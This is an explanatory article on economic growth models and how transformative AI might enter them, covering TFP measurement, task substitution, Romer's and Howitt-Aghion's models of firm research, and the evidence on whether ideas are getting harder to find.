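# Economic growth from transformative AI and the role of firms in turning it into output

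## What growth models measure and where AI would enter them

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists attribute most of the long-run rise in income per person to new knowledge, meaning better designs, methods and products, and firms do most of the paid work of finding that knowledge and putting it to use. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would outdo people at most intellectual work and that anyone could copy cheaply. Firms with access to it could buy the thinking behind new products instead of hiring people to do it. Some economists expect that this would lead to explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, while others expect a slow acceleration over many decades. Both groups use the same few tools, nearly all of which predate the AI they are now used to study.

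### Output, inputs and the part left over

Output, written Y, is the value of what an economy produces in a year, corrected for changes in prices. Firms produce it with capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L. The production function ties the three together:

Y = A·F(K, L)

F describes how capital and labour combine, and A is how much a given combination yields. A represents the stock of ideas in the broadest sense, from chemistry to warehouse layout.

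A common choice for F is K^0.35 · L^0.65. The exponents match the average shares of income that went to capital and labour in US private business between 1950 and 2023, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculated in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 27 percent, and ten times the machines for the same workers bring a little over twice the output. Economists call this diminishing returns. A second computer on a clerk's desk, for example, adds less than the first did. Machines also wear out. An economy that saves a fixed fraction of its income therefore eventually needs all its saving to replace old machines, and capital then contributes no further growth.

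Raising A does not run into this limit, because A multiplies everything else. Doubling A doubles output at any level of K and L. The higher income then pays for more machines, so output nearly triples in the long run with the exponents above. Designs are also nonrival (any number of workers can use one at once), while a machine serves only the few people who stand at it.

Nobody can observe A directly, so statisticians measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), reported that output of private nonfarm businesses grew 2.6 percent in 2025, capital input 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Weighting capital by 0.35 and labour by 0.65 gives combined input growth of about 1.7 percent, matching the Bureau's figure. TFP growth is the remainder,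 which the Bureau puts at 0.8 percent (subtracting the rounded figures gives 0.9). TFP in private business grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year over 1950–2023.

TFP is a residual, so it measures ideas only roughly. It includes the effects of misused resources and of errors in counting the inputs. It also leaves out some ideas, because the Bureau counts research and development and software as capital. In 2024 this kind of intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7 percent growth in capital input. Much of firms' research spending therefore raises measured K, and TFP captures what the research yields beyond a normal return, including whatever other firms learn from it without paying.

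The weights in this calculation come from the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. In a competitive market, a firm hires until the last hour of work adds just what it costs in wages. Labour's share of income then equals the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by one percent, so a share of 0.65 can serve as both an exponent and a weight. Automation may also show up in the labour share, because when a machine takes over a task, the pay for that task goes to the machine's owner.

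The labor share in US nonfarm business was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest level since its series began in 1947. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.65 above, which is a seventy-year average from a different set of accounts. The evidence so far points to causes other than AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. The New York Fed (2026) found that the fall since the pandemic followed the business cycle and shifts of activity across the economy in much the same way as earlier falls.

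### Two percent a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that pace, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over the whole period. Growth has been almost steady apart from a dip during the Depression and a rebound during the Second World War.

The Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quotes a list of major inventions that the Stanford economist Charles Jones drew up for that journal: electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Several of these also automated part of the work of research through better instruments. Surprisingly, none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Computing is the most extreme case. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times as many transistors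 as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that nobody is 100 million times more productive.

This history can be read in two ways. In the reading Jones labels "business as usual", the great inventions kept growth from slowing down, and AI may simply be the next one, sustaining 2 percent growth for another few decades. He considers this pessimistic but possible. In the other reading, AI differs in kind because it would automate the intelligence that produced all the earlier inventions. Nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without electricity, so the growth record cannot settle which reading is right. It does show that a very important technology need not raise the growth rate.

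Extending the growth trend forward has worked well as a forecast, but Jones warns elsewhere that growth theory gives reasons why future growth could be slower or faster than 2 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones begin their work on AI by asking how to reconcile its arrival with growth rates and a capital share that had long been constant.

In the latest figures, US output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), the same as its average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

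### Tasks, and how well one makes up for another

The formula Y = A·F(K, L) treats capital as a single quantity and does not show which jobs machines do. This limits its use for studying AI, which takes over some kinds of work and leaves others alone. Economists therefore often use a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each performed by labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. In Jones and Tonetti's version, a firm compares how much work it gets from a dollar of machine rental and from a dollar of wages, so it may use a machine that works worse than a person if the machine is cheap enough. Below, f is the share of tasks that AI performs.

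Within a task, then, machine and worker are interchangeable. Between tasks they may not be, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take an engineering office whose output depends on two tasks, calculation (X₁) and site inspection (X₂), of equal weight:

Y = [½·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this reduces to Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂). Start with one unit of each task, which gives one unit of output and pays half the income to each. Then let software raise calculation tenfold while inspection stays at one. Output becomes 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. With unlimited calculation it would reach 2 and stop there. Other values of σ give very different results:

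| σ | Output with 10 times the calculation | Output with unlimited calculation | Calculation's share of income at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | unlimited | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | unlimited | 76% |

When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a task that improves slowly is a weak link that holds back total output. When σ is 1 or higher, enough calculation can make up for any lack of inspection. The last column shows what to look for in data. When σ is below 1, the task that becomes abundant earns a shrinking share of income.

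Computers have followed that pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. They also cite the many studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which almost always find an elasticity below 1. One survey finds a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits for σ because they include the extra flexibility firms gain by moving tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ.

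This is decent evidence that σ was below 1 in the past, but it comes from an economy in which machines did some tasks and people did the rest. It is less certain that the same value would hold if machines could do most of the thinking.

### What counts as transformative

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, start from the observation that firms have been the main organisers of knowledge and hence a driver of growth. They define transformative AI by two assumed properties. Its capabilities spread easily, and they are good enough to "surpass human intellectual capacities in most domains". The picture they have in mind is a "datacenter full of geniuses" open to everybody, a phrase they take from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They make no claim about how likely this is. (Chatterji was chief economist of OpenAI, another AI company, when the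 chapter came out, though OpenAI did not support the work.)

Present AI tools have the first property and only part of the second. In February 2026 Jones cited a model that beat every human candidate on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer. That exam was a short, well-specified task in one field, whereas the definition requires superiority across most intellectual work, including the decisions that executives now make. A study of a firm that gave its programmers an AI assistant is therefore evidence about present tools, and applies to transformative AI only with further assumptions.

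There is also a level of AI capability above which growth models might no longer describe firms. Chatterji and colleagues call their scenario "minimally transformative" because the AI in it is not an all-knowing planner. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that markets are needed to bring it together. An AI that could gather all of it and compute the best use of every resource might make markets unnecessary, and then firms would no longer be a meaningful thing to study. Chatterji and colleagues doubt that greater intelligence would automatically make this possible, since dividing scarce resources among agents with diverse wishes is a hard computation even for very advanced systems. Below that level, firms still buy inputs and compete with each other, and growth models can still describe them.

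### Intelligence in two places

To bring such AI into the production function, Chatterji and colleagues add an input I, for intelligence:

Y = A(I)·F(K, L, I)

I appears twice, and the two appearances are separate claims about the world.

Intelligence inside F performs tasks such as drafting contracts, answering customers and keeping accounts. An hour of computing spent on one contract cannot be spent on another, so I in this role resembles a machine or an employee and has the same diminishing returns. The output gained from adding more I depends on how many tasks it can do and on σ. Its contribution stops growing once the quantity of I stops growing.

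In the A term, intelligence produces new ideas, such as a better battery or a cheaper way to route parcels. These ideas make all capital and labour more productive, and they remain in use after the AI that found them is put to other work. Chatterji and colleagues refer here to Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which growth comes from people whom firms pay to invent. The notation A(I) is less specific than that model. It makes productivity depend on intelligence but leaves open whether more intelligence brings a single improvement or a permanently faster stream of them, and much of the dispute over explosive growth is about which of these would happen.

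Invented numbers can illustrate how much the two claims differ. Suppose AI earns 10 percent of income for the work it does. Doubling the amount of AI then gives a one-time gain in output of about 7 percent. Suppose instead that doubling the AI used in research raises TFP growth from 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year and keeps it there. The gain is barely noticeable after one year, but it passes 7 percent during the sixth, and after thirty years output is about 42 percent higher than it would have been. The weak point of the second calculation is the assumption that growth stays at 2.4 percent, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

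Official statistics will not separate the two roles cleanly. If statisticians undercount the AI that firms use, the output from its ordinary work also ends up in the leftover, so measured TFP rises even when there are no new ideas.

Chatterji and colleagues argue that economists would need no new theory if AI were only one more input. Intelligence would have a rental price, just as labour has a wage, and firms would buy it until the last unit added no more value than it cost. A firm that could install it with less disruption than its rivals would earn extra profit until they caught up. Textbooks already cover all of this, and the remaining difficulties would mostly be in measurement.

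They attribute the strain to the kind of input AI would be. Expert talent is scarce and expensive, and the next expert costs as much as the last one. Transformative AI is expensive to build, but after that another unit of expert work costs almost nothing. (A price of exactly zero is a limiting case, since running the system still takes chips and electricity.) Economists usually treat labour as the input that firms can adjust quickly and knowledge as the one that takes years to build. AI could reverse this, since a firm could copy expertise in an afternoon and then spend years reorganising its staff and procedures to use it.

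Growth models assume that thinking comes from people, as it always has, and people are slow to train and impossible to copy. In these models, research effort can therefore grow only as fast as a society can find researchers, and some tasks can be done only by human workers. Theories of the firm assume that few people have the expertise a firm needs, and theories of innovation assume that an inventor can keep a good idea secret long enough to profit from it. Which of these assumptions fail when a firm can buy thinking as compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on?

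## Why firms pay for new ideas and why ideas make economies grow

Most of these assumptions go back to two models from the early 1990s. Before then, economists usually assumed that the stock of ideas, A, grew by itself or as a by-product of other activity. The newer models explain why a company would spend its own money on discovery and how much growth that spending brings. Both depend on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine.

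### Nonrivalry and excludability

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) describes goods by two attributes. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents others from using it, as with a drill or an hour of a plumber's time. It is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends only on what the good is, while excludability also depends on the law and on devices such as locks and encryption.

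People easily confuse rivalry and excludability because most ordinary goods have both. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival but in practice not excludable, since guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Basic science is neither rival nor excludable. Computer code is nonrival, but its owner can exclude others through copyright or copy protection. Ideas that are nonrival but excludable, like code, matter most for growth because a firm will pay to create an idea only if it can keep some of the benefit.

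Unlike an idea, a skill is tied to one person. Someone who can add, to use Romer's example, can be in only one place and work on only a few problems at a time. Training a second person costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. An idea such as a design outlives its inventor, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. The stock of designs can therefore grow without limit, unlike any one person's skills.

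### Why discovery needs prices above cost

Romer's argument has three premises. The first is that growth comes mainly from better instructions for combining raw materials. For example, the only visual use of iron oxide was once as a pigment, but by 1990 manufacturers were coating videotape with it. The second is that people develop such instructions largely in response to market incentives, even if the underlying science (here electromagnetism) came from universities. The third is that once someone has paid to create a set of instructions, anyone who has them can reuse them at no extra cost.

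Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours engineering a hard disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. Since doubling the physical inputs doubles output, doubling the design effort as well must more than double it. With 20,000 hours of engineering, the firm would have produced a drive with 30 megabytes instead of 20, and two factories making it would produce three times the original storage. Economists call this increasing returns to ideas and objects together. In the formula Y = A·F(K, L), doubling K and L doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it.

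When production has increasing returns, competitive prices don't cover all of a firm's costs. Competition between sellers of the same product pushes its price down to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. At that price, a firm can pay for its factory and production workers but not for the engineers who designed the product. With the exponents used earlier, capital earns 35 percent of income in a competitive market and labour earns 65 percent, so nothing is left to pay for the design.

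Some invented prices show the size of the problem. Suppose the engineering costs $1 million and each drive costs $50 to make:

| Drives sold | Cost per drive, including the design | Profit at a price of $50 | Profit at a price of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,050 | −$1 million | −$990,000 |
| 100,000 | $60 | −$1 million | 0 |
| 10 million | $50.10 | −$1 million | $99 million |

At a price of $50, the firm recovers none of the design cost no matter how many drives it sells, so a firm that expects this won't hire the engineers. With a markup of $10, it breaks even at 100,000 drives and earns $10 on each one after that. The profit from the same engineering work therefore depends on the size of the market, which is why Romer expects larger markets, including those that trade opens up, to bring more research and faster growth.

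Firms will do research only if something lets them charge more than marginal cost. In Romer's model, a permanent patent does this. Anyone can enter the business of inventing, and would-be producers bid for each design until its price equals the present value of all the monopoly profits it will bring. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a design that costs $1 million has to earn $50,000 a year above production costs. The patent holder therefore earns only a normal return on the investment, despite having market power.

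Earlier growth models avoided the problem by dropping one of the premises. Robert Solow's 1956 model treated technology as free to everyone and left its origin unexplained. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model treated it as a side effect of investment in machines. Firms don't deliberately pay for research in either model. In Romer's 1986 model, firms paid for research out of competitive earnings. He rejected this approach in 1990 because paying for the factory and the workers uses up all of those earnings.

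### From researchers to growth

A patent protects only one of the two uses of a design. The owner of a patented product can stop others from making it, but cannot stop another inventor from reading the patent and learning something useful for a different product. Every design therefore adds to a stock of knowledge that all researchers share. Romer expresses this in an ideas production function, the equation that says how much new knowledge a given research effort yields:

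new ideas per year = δ × researchers × A

δ (delta) measures how productive researchers are, and Romer counts researchers by their education and training. A appears on the right side of the equation because past discoveries help researchers make new ones. An engineer today may have spent as many years in school as one a century ago, but can draw on a hundred more years of solved problems.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

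growth rate of A = δ × researchers

One more step leads to output. A in this model counts the designs for different kinds of machine, and firms use the same number of machines of each kind. Twice as many designs, with the machines built to match, let the same workforce produce twice as much. (A is therefore not quite the TFP multiplier of the earlier formula, since part of the gain comes from the added machines.) Output then grows at the same rate as ideas:

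growth rate of Y = δ × researchers

Suppose one million researchers start with 1,000 designs and add 20 in a year, a growth rate of 2 percent. When the stock reaches 2,000, the same researchers add 40 a year, which is still 2 percent. Hiring a second million raises growth to 4 percent for as long as they stay. Under this equation, then, adding intelligence to research makes improvements arrive permanently faster rather than giving a one-time gain.

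This result requires each researcher's output of ideas to rise in exact proportion to A. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If existing knowledge helped researchers less as it accumulated, growth would slow. Romer saw no evidence of that in recent history, but Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth had not.

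In the same model, growth depends on the number of skilled people, so a large population alone does not bring fast growth. The model also implies that the market puts too few skilled people into research, because inventors earn nothing from what later inventors learn from their work.

### When a new product destroys the profits of the old one

Products in Romer's model never compete closely with each other, so a good design earns money forever. He acknowledged that this was unrealistic and that it ruled out obsolescence. Howitt and Aghion (1992) made obsolescence central to their theory in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had already argued that new products drive growth by making old ones obsolete, but according to the economics site VoxEU (2025), his idea remained largely descriptive for fifty years until Howitt and Aghion gave it a mathematical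 form.

An innovation in their model is a better version of something that already exists. Its inventor takes over the market and keeps it until someone else improves on the product again. Discoveries arrive by chance, and more research makes them more likely. The value of an innovation is therefore

value = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of being replaced)

A design that earns $50,000 a year is worth $1 million at 5 percent interest if nobody ever replaces it. With a 10 percent chance of replacement each year, it is worth only about $333,000. That chance rises with the amount of research other firms will do, so Howitt and Aghion find that firms do less research today when they expect more of it tomorrow.

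Growth still continues because each innovator improves on the previous one's product. If each improvement raises productivity by 20 percent and one arrives every ten years on average, productivity grows by about 1.8 percent a year.

In the model, outsiders also have more reason to innovate than the current leader. Suppose the leader earns $50,000 a year and an improved product would earn $60,000. The leader would gain $10,000 a year from inventing it, while an outsider would gain the full $60,000. In the basic version, outsiders therefore do all the research.

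However, $50,000 of the outsider's $60,000 is profit taken from the old leader, not a gain to the economy. Economists call this business stealing, and it can lead firms to do too much research. But firms can also do too little, because later inventors use their knowledge for free, as in Romer's model. Economists cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Who does the research and who gains from it

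American companies performed 77 percent of the country's research and development (R&D) in 2024 and funded 75 percent of it, according to the *Executive Summary* of the 2026 indicators from NCSES, the federal statistical centre for science and engineering. Total R&D was 3.4 percent of GDP. The federal government was still the largest funder of basic research, funding 40 percent of it, compared with 34 percent for business.

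Company research mostly turns knowledge into products. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* shows that 79 percent of what firms spent on R&D in the United States in 2023 went to development and only 6 percent to basic research. Firms paid for 88 percent of the $722 billion total from their own funds. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports the newest survey total, $765 billion for 2024. This division of labour fits Romer's premises well, since firms pay for the part of discovery whose results they can sell and the government pays for much of the rest.

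Spending alone does not prove that research makes firms more productive, but data on patents and sales are consistent with it. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked patents to census records of US companies from 1977 to 2021. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over the period. The result is a correlation, and patents cover only some ideas.

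*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) used data on all private nonfarm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most growth came from incumbents, which fits less well with the picture of outsiders overthrowing them. It also concluded that improving existing products contributed more than inventing entirely new ones. Incumbents' improvements to their own products appear to have mattered more than creative destruction, as NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* reports. Garcia-Macia and colleagues give Boeing's replacement of its 747 with the 777 as an example of the first and Apple's displacement of Nokia as an example of the second.

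They inferred innovations from jobs rather than observing them directly. Firms less than five years old employ a modest share of workers, so they probably account for a modest share of growth. This method could miss some of what entrants do, for instance when a threat from a start-up pushes an established firm to improve. Research spending fits this conclusion, though size is only a rough guide to age. Companies with fewer than 250 employees performed 9 percent of business R&D in 2023, according to NCSES, although those that did research spent 11 percent of their sales on it, about twice the rate of larger firms.

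Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tested whether business stealing outweighs the knowledge that firms pick up from each other. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), they studied US companies over 1981–2001. They used patents to measure how similar firms were in technology, and separately measured how similar their products were. Research by firms with similar technology made a firm more productive, while research by direct competitors lowered its market value. The benefit was much larger than the harm. They estimated that the private return on R&D, which goes to the firm that pays for it, was about 21 percent, and that the social return, which includes the effects on other firms, was about 55 percent.

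In a 2019 update, Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen found that research spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, and that the social return to research was about four times the private return. This evidence supports Romer's conclusion that firms do too little research, at least for the United States. The exact ratio is less certain because it depends on how researchers measure closeness between firms.

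Customers gain too, because competition eventually passes most improvements on to them as lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits and prices over 1948–2001 and estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of technological advance. He estimated that they kept around 7 percent at first, and that competition then reduced this extra profit by about a fifth each year.

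Even this small share can be enough to pay for research. An idea worth $1 billion to society would bring its creator about $22 million, which is a good return if the idea cost $10 million to find. Nordhaus's figure is an average that includes advances no firm paid for, so it does not measure the return on a typical research project. But it shows that most of the benefit from new ideas goes to people who did not create them. Innovators might not keep even this share if AI made ideas cheap to find and copy.

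### The scarce input is human time

In both Romer's model and Howitt and Aghion's, the number of skilled people limits discovery, and any skilled person who moves into research has to leave the production of goods. Romer left machines and ordinary labour out of research to keep the mathematics simple, and he fixed the total supply of skill. He argued that even in a more realistic model this supply would eventually reach a limit, because people have only so many years to learn.

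Company accounts show the same dependence on people. US firms paid for $681 billion of domestic R&D in 2023. Pay, stock compensation and temporary staff made up about $450 billion of this, or 66 percent, based on amounts in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates*. Equipment and depreciation made up about 5 percent. A firm that wanted to double its research in 2023 mainly had to hire more people.

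AI could remove the distinction between a skill and a design, because a firm can copy a skill held in software as easily as a blueprint. Research effort would still be rival, since it takes up computing time, but firms could expand it by buying compute instead of waiting for people to grow up and train. An economy could then use its own output to build more of the "researchers" in Romer's equation. How much growth this would bring depends on whether additional research still yields ideas at the rate he assumed.

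## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

In Romer's equation, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, but data from the past century do not fit this. US research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. If growth had kept pace with research, an economy growing at 2 percent in the 1930s would be growing at 40 percent now. Inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

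Some economists conclude that each advance takes more research than the last. Others think research is as productive as ever and that something outside research is holding growth back.

### Jones's repair

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones kept the idea that firms' research drives growth but weakened the help that researchers get from past discoveries. In the notation used here, his equation is

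new ideas per year = δ × researchers × A^(1−β)

β measures the strength of diminishing returns in research. At β = 0 the equation is Romer's. Between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still makes researchers more productive, but less than in proportion. Above 1, each discovery makes the next one harder, as it would if people found the easy ideas first.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × researchers / A^β

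Since A keeps rising, a fixed number of researchers now brings slower and slower growth. For growth to hold steady, the number of researchers has to rise as fast as A^β does, which means that

long-run growth rate of A = growth rate of researchers / β

Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers increases, not on how many there are. A country can raise the share of its people who do research for a while, but not past 100 percent, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. In *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, Jones (1998) explains that a research subsidy therefore raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, and that without population growth, steady exponential growth eventually stops. Economists call such a model semi-endogenous because firms still create growth by paying for research, but the long-run rate depends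 on population growth, which the model takes as given.

With β = 3.1 and a population growing 1 percent a year, A would grow about 0.3 percent a year in the long run, a quarter of the average US rate since 1950. The United States has done better because research grew much faster than the population. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes more than fifty years of above-normal growth to rising education, better use of talent and other resources, and a rising share of effort going to research. He warns that growth could slow markedly once these gains run out, though AI that replaces researchers might counteract the slowdown.

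### What doubling the researchers does

The two equations predict very different effects from a one-time increase in research. Consider two economies in which A grows 1.2 percent a year. The first follows Romer's equation and has a constant number of researchers. The second follows Jones's equation with β = 3.1, so its research effort must grow 3.7 percent a year (3.1 × 1.2) to sustain that growth. Suppose both economies double their researchers overnight, and the number in the second then keeps growing 3.7 percent a year.

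| Years after the doubling | Growth of A, Romer | Growth of A, β = 3.1 | Gain in A, Romer | Gain in A, β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 13% | 9% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 42% | 18% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 225% | 25% |

In Jones's economy, doubling the number of researchers raises A by at most 25 percent over the level it would otherwise have reached. Growth eventually returns to 1.2 percent, so the ratio of researchers to A^β must return to its old value. With twice as many researchers, A^β must also double, which means A must rise by a factor of 2^(1/β). For β = 3.1, that is 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

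A gain of 25 percent is still worth having, since it equals about nineteen years of ordinary growth. The two economies look much alike for the first several years, so a burst of growth after a large increase in research would not show which equation is right.

Alwyn Young proposed a different fix in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998). In his model, a larger economy has more products and spreads its researchers over them, so each product gets no more research than before. The growth rate then stays constant even though research within each product is as productive as Romer assumed. Jones objected that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up with population again. If it grows faster, research per product falls, and long-run growth depends on population growth.

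### Measuring β

Young's repair can be tested by following single products. Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this for several products in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and also studied firms and the whole economy. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on equipment is also counted as researchers.

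Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by almost 7 percent a year. Growth in the number of products elsewhere in the economy cannot explain this decline, because it is measured within a single product.

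β follows from these figures. If δ has not changed, research productivity falls β percent for every 1 percent rise in A, so β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of A. For chips this gives 7/35, or 0.2. A 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* contains estimates for many other cases, including these:

| What improves | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
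|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed companies | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |

The published estimate for the whole economy is 3.1. The ranges for crops reflect different ways of counting research, and those for companies reflect different measures of success, such as sales or employment.

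Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, despite chips' lower β, because A rose much faster for chips. Each doubling of transistor density raised the research needed for the next one by only about 15 percent (2^0.2), but density doubled every two years. In the economy as a whole, a doubling of A raises the research effort needed to keep growth steady more than eightfold (2^3.1), but A takes half a century or more to double.

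The company figures come from listed firms that reported research spending. Among 469 firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow over three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell ninefold on average, and it rose at only 12 percent of them. The main sample excluded firms whose sales had shrunk, which could distort the result. When they included these firms and set very low growth rates to 1 percent, the fall was still six- to eightfold.

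Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why proportional growth should be the benchmark for ideas. This objection is strong for chips. The number of transistors a researcher adds to a chip each year is more than 100,000 times what it was in 1971, and only the percentage gain per researcher has fallen. The objection is much weaker for the whole economy. At 1.5 percent a year, productivity (A) rose less than fourfold between 1930 and 2015 while research rose about twentyfold, so even the absolute gain per researcher shrank. Living standards also grow in percentages, so the proportional measure is the relevant one for the long-run growth rate.

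In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review published by the OECD, Clancy found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. Researchers disagree about whether ideas explain the data.

### Counting patents instead

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues observed TFP growth and research spending, not ideas themselves, and attributed the widening gap between the two to research. Fort and colleagues separately examined how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents to measure ideas. They found the same puzzle in census data covering nearly all private employers outside farming, where R&D spending nearly tripled between the late 1970s and the 2010s while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

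The study measures research productivity as patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research. By this measure, productivity rose by about half overall but fell among listed companies, the pattern that had led economists to build models like Jones's. But listed companies have become less representative of US patenting. Their share of matched US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, and the share of patents from manufacturers, which earlier studies concentrated on, fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.

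Fort and colleagues then estimated how patenting changes when a given firm raises its research spending. A 1 percent rise in R&D went with a 0.26 percent rise in patents in the late 1970s and a 0.48 percent rise in 2012–2016. These elasticities don't prove cause and effect, because a firm with good prospects may both spend more and patent more.

Fort and colleagues also tested whether patenting had declined across all firms together, after accounting for research spending. Only two of their 18 tests showed a clear long-run decline, but one of these was the most obvious test, which compares patent grants with R&D spending. Total grants grew more slowly than R&D spending alone would have predicted, and they concede that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain. Most of the tests that used more selective measures of patent quality did not show a clear decline.

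A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker at the start of the period and 3.7 points more at the end. But the part of growth that all patenting firms share, whatever their patents, size or age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily. Between 2007 and 2017, growth in these firms' patents predicted a rise in their total sales of about 2 percent every five years, while the remaining factors, apart from employment, lowered sales.

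### The same data under two definitions

The findings conflict partly because the papers define research productivity differently. Bloom and colleagues define it as the growth rate of ideas per researcher, while Fort and colleagues define it as the number of new ideas per dollar, which can rise even as the first measure falls.

R&D spending rose about 2.9-fold and patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so yearly patents rose a bit more than fourfold. Suppose, for illustration, that the stock of patents tripled over the same years. The stock would then be growing about 1.45 times as fast as at the start, but on nearly three times the research spending, so its growth rate per dollar would have halved even though patents per dollar rose. Under Romer's equation, patents per dollar should have tripled along with the stock. A 1.5-fold rise instead implies a β of about 0.6, which is above zero but far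 below 3.1.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents a year do not guarantee a higher growth rate of patents. They add that the growth rate of the total US patent stock did rise over the period, which they see as inconsistent with that rate falling steadily as patents accumulate. However, the rate would have had to nearly triple to match Romer's prediction. Their evidence therefore weakens the case for a large β but does not support a β of zero.

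### Are patents ideas, and is TFP?

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of new ideas because firms keep many inventions secret, and a patent may cover anything from a trivial change to a new industry. To account for these differences in importance, Fort and colleagues also count citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar over the whole period. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell sharply, and had begun to recover by the end of the period. This suggests that research within one technology has diminishing returns, but that new technologies occasionally make research more productive again.

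Fort and colleagues also argue that if patents had become less meaningful, their link to growth should have weakened, and it did not. This is a reasonable check, but sales per worker is an imperfect measure of productivity. A firm can raise it by charging higher prices or by taking customers from a rival, and neither adds to the economy's output as a new method would. Bloom and colleagues also note in their 2017 draft that, in many standard models, a firm that becomes more productive hires more people until its sales per worker are no higher than other firms'.

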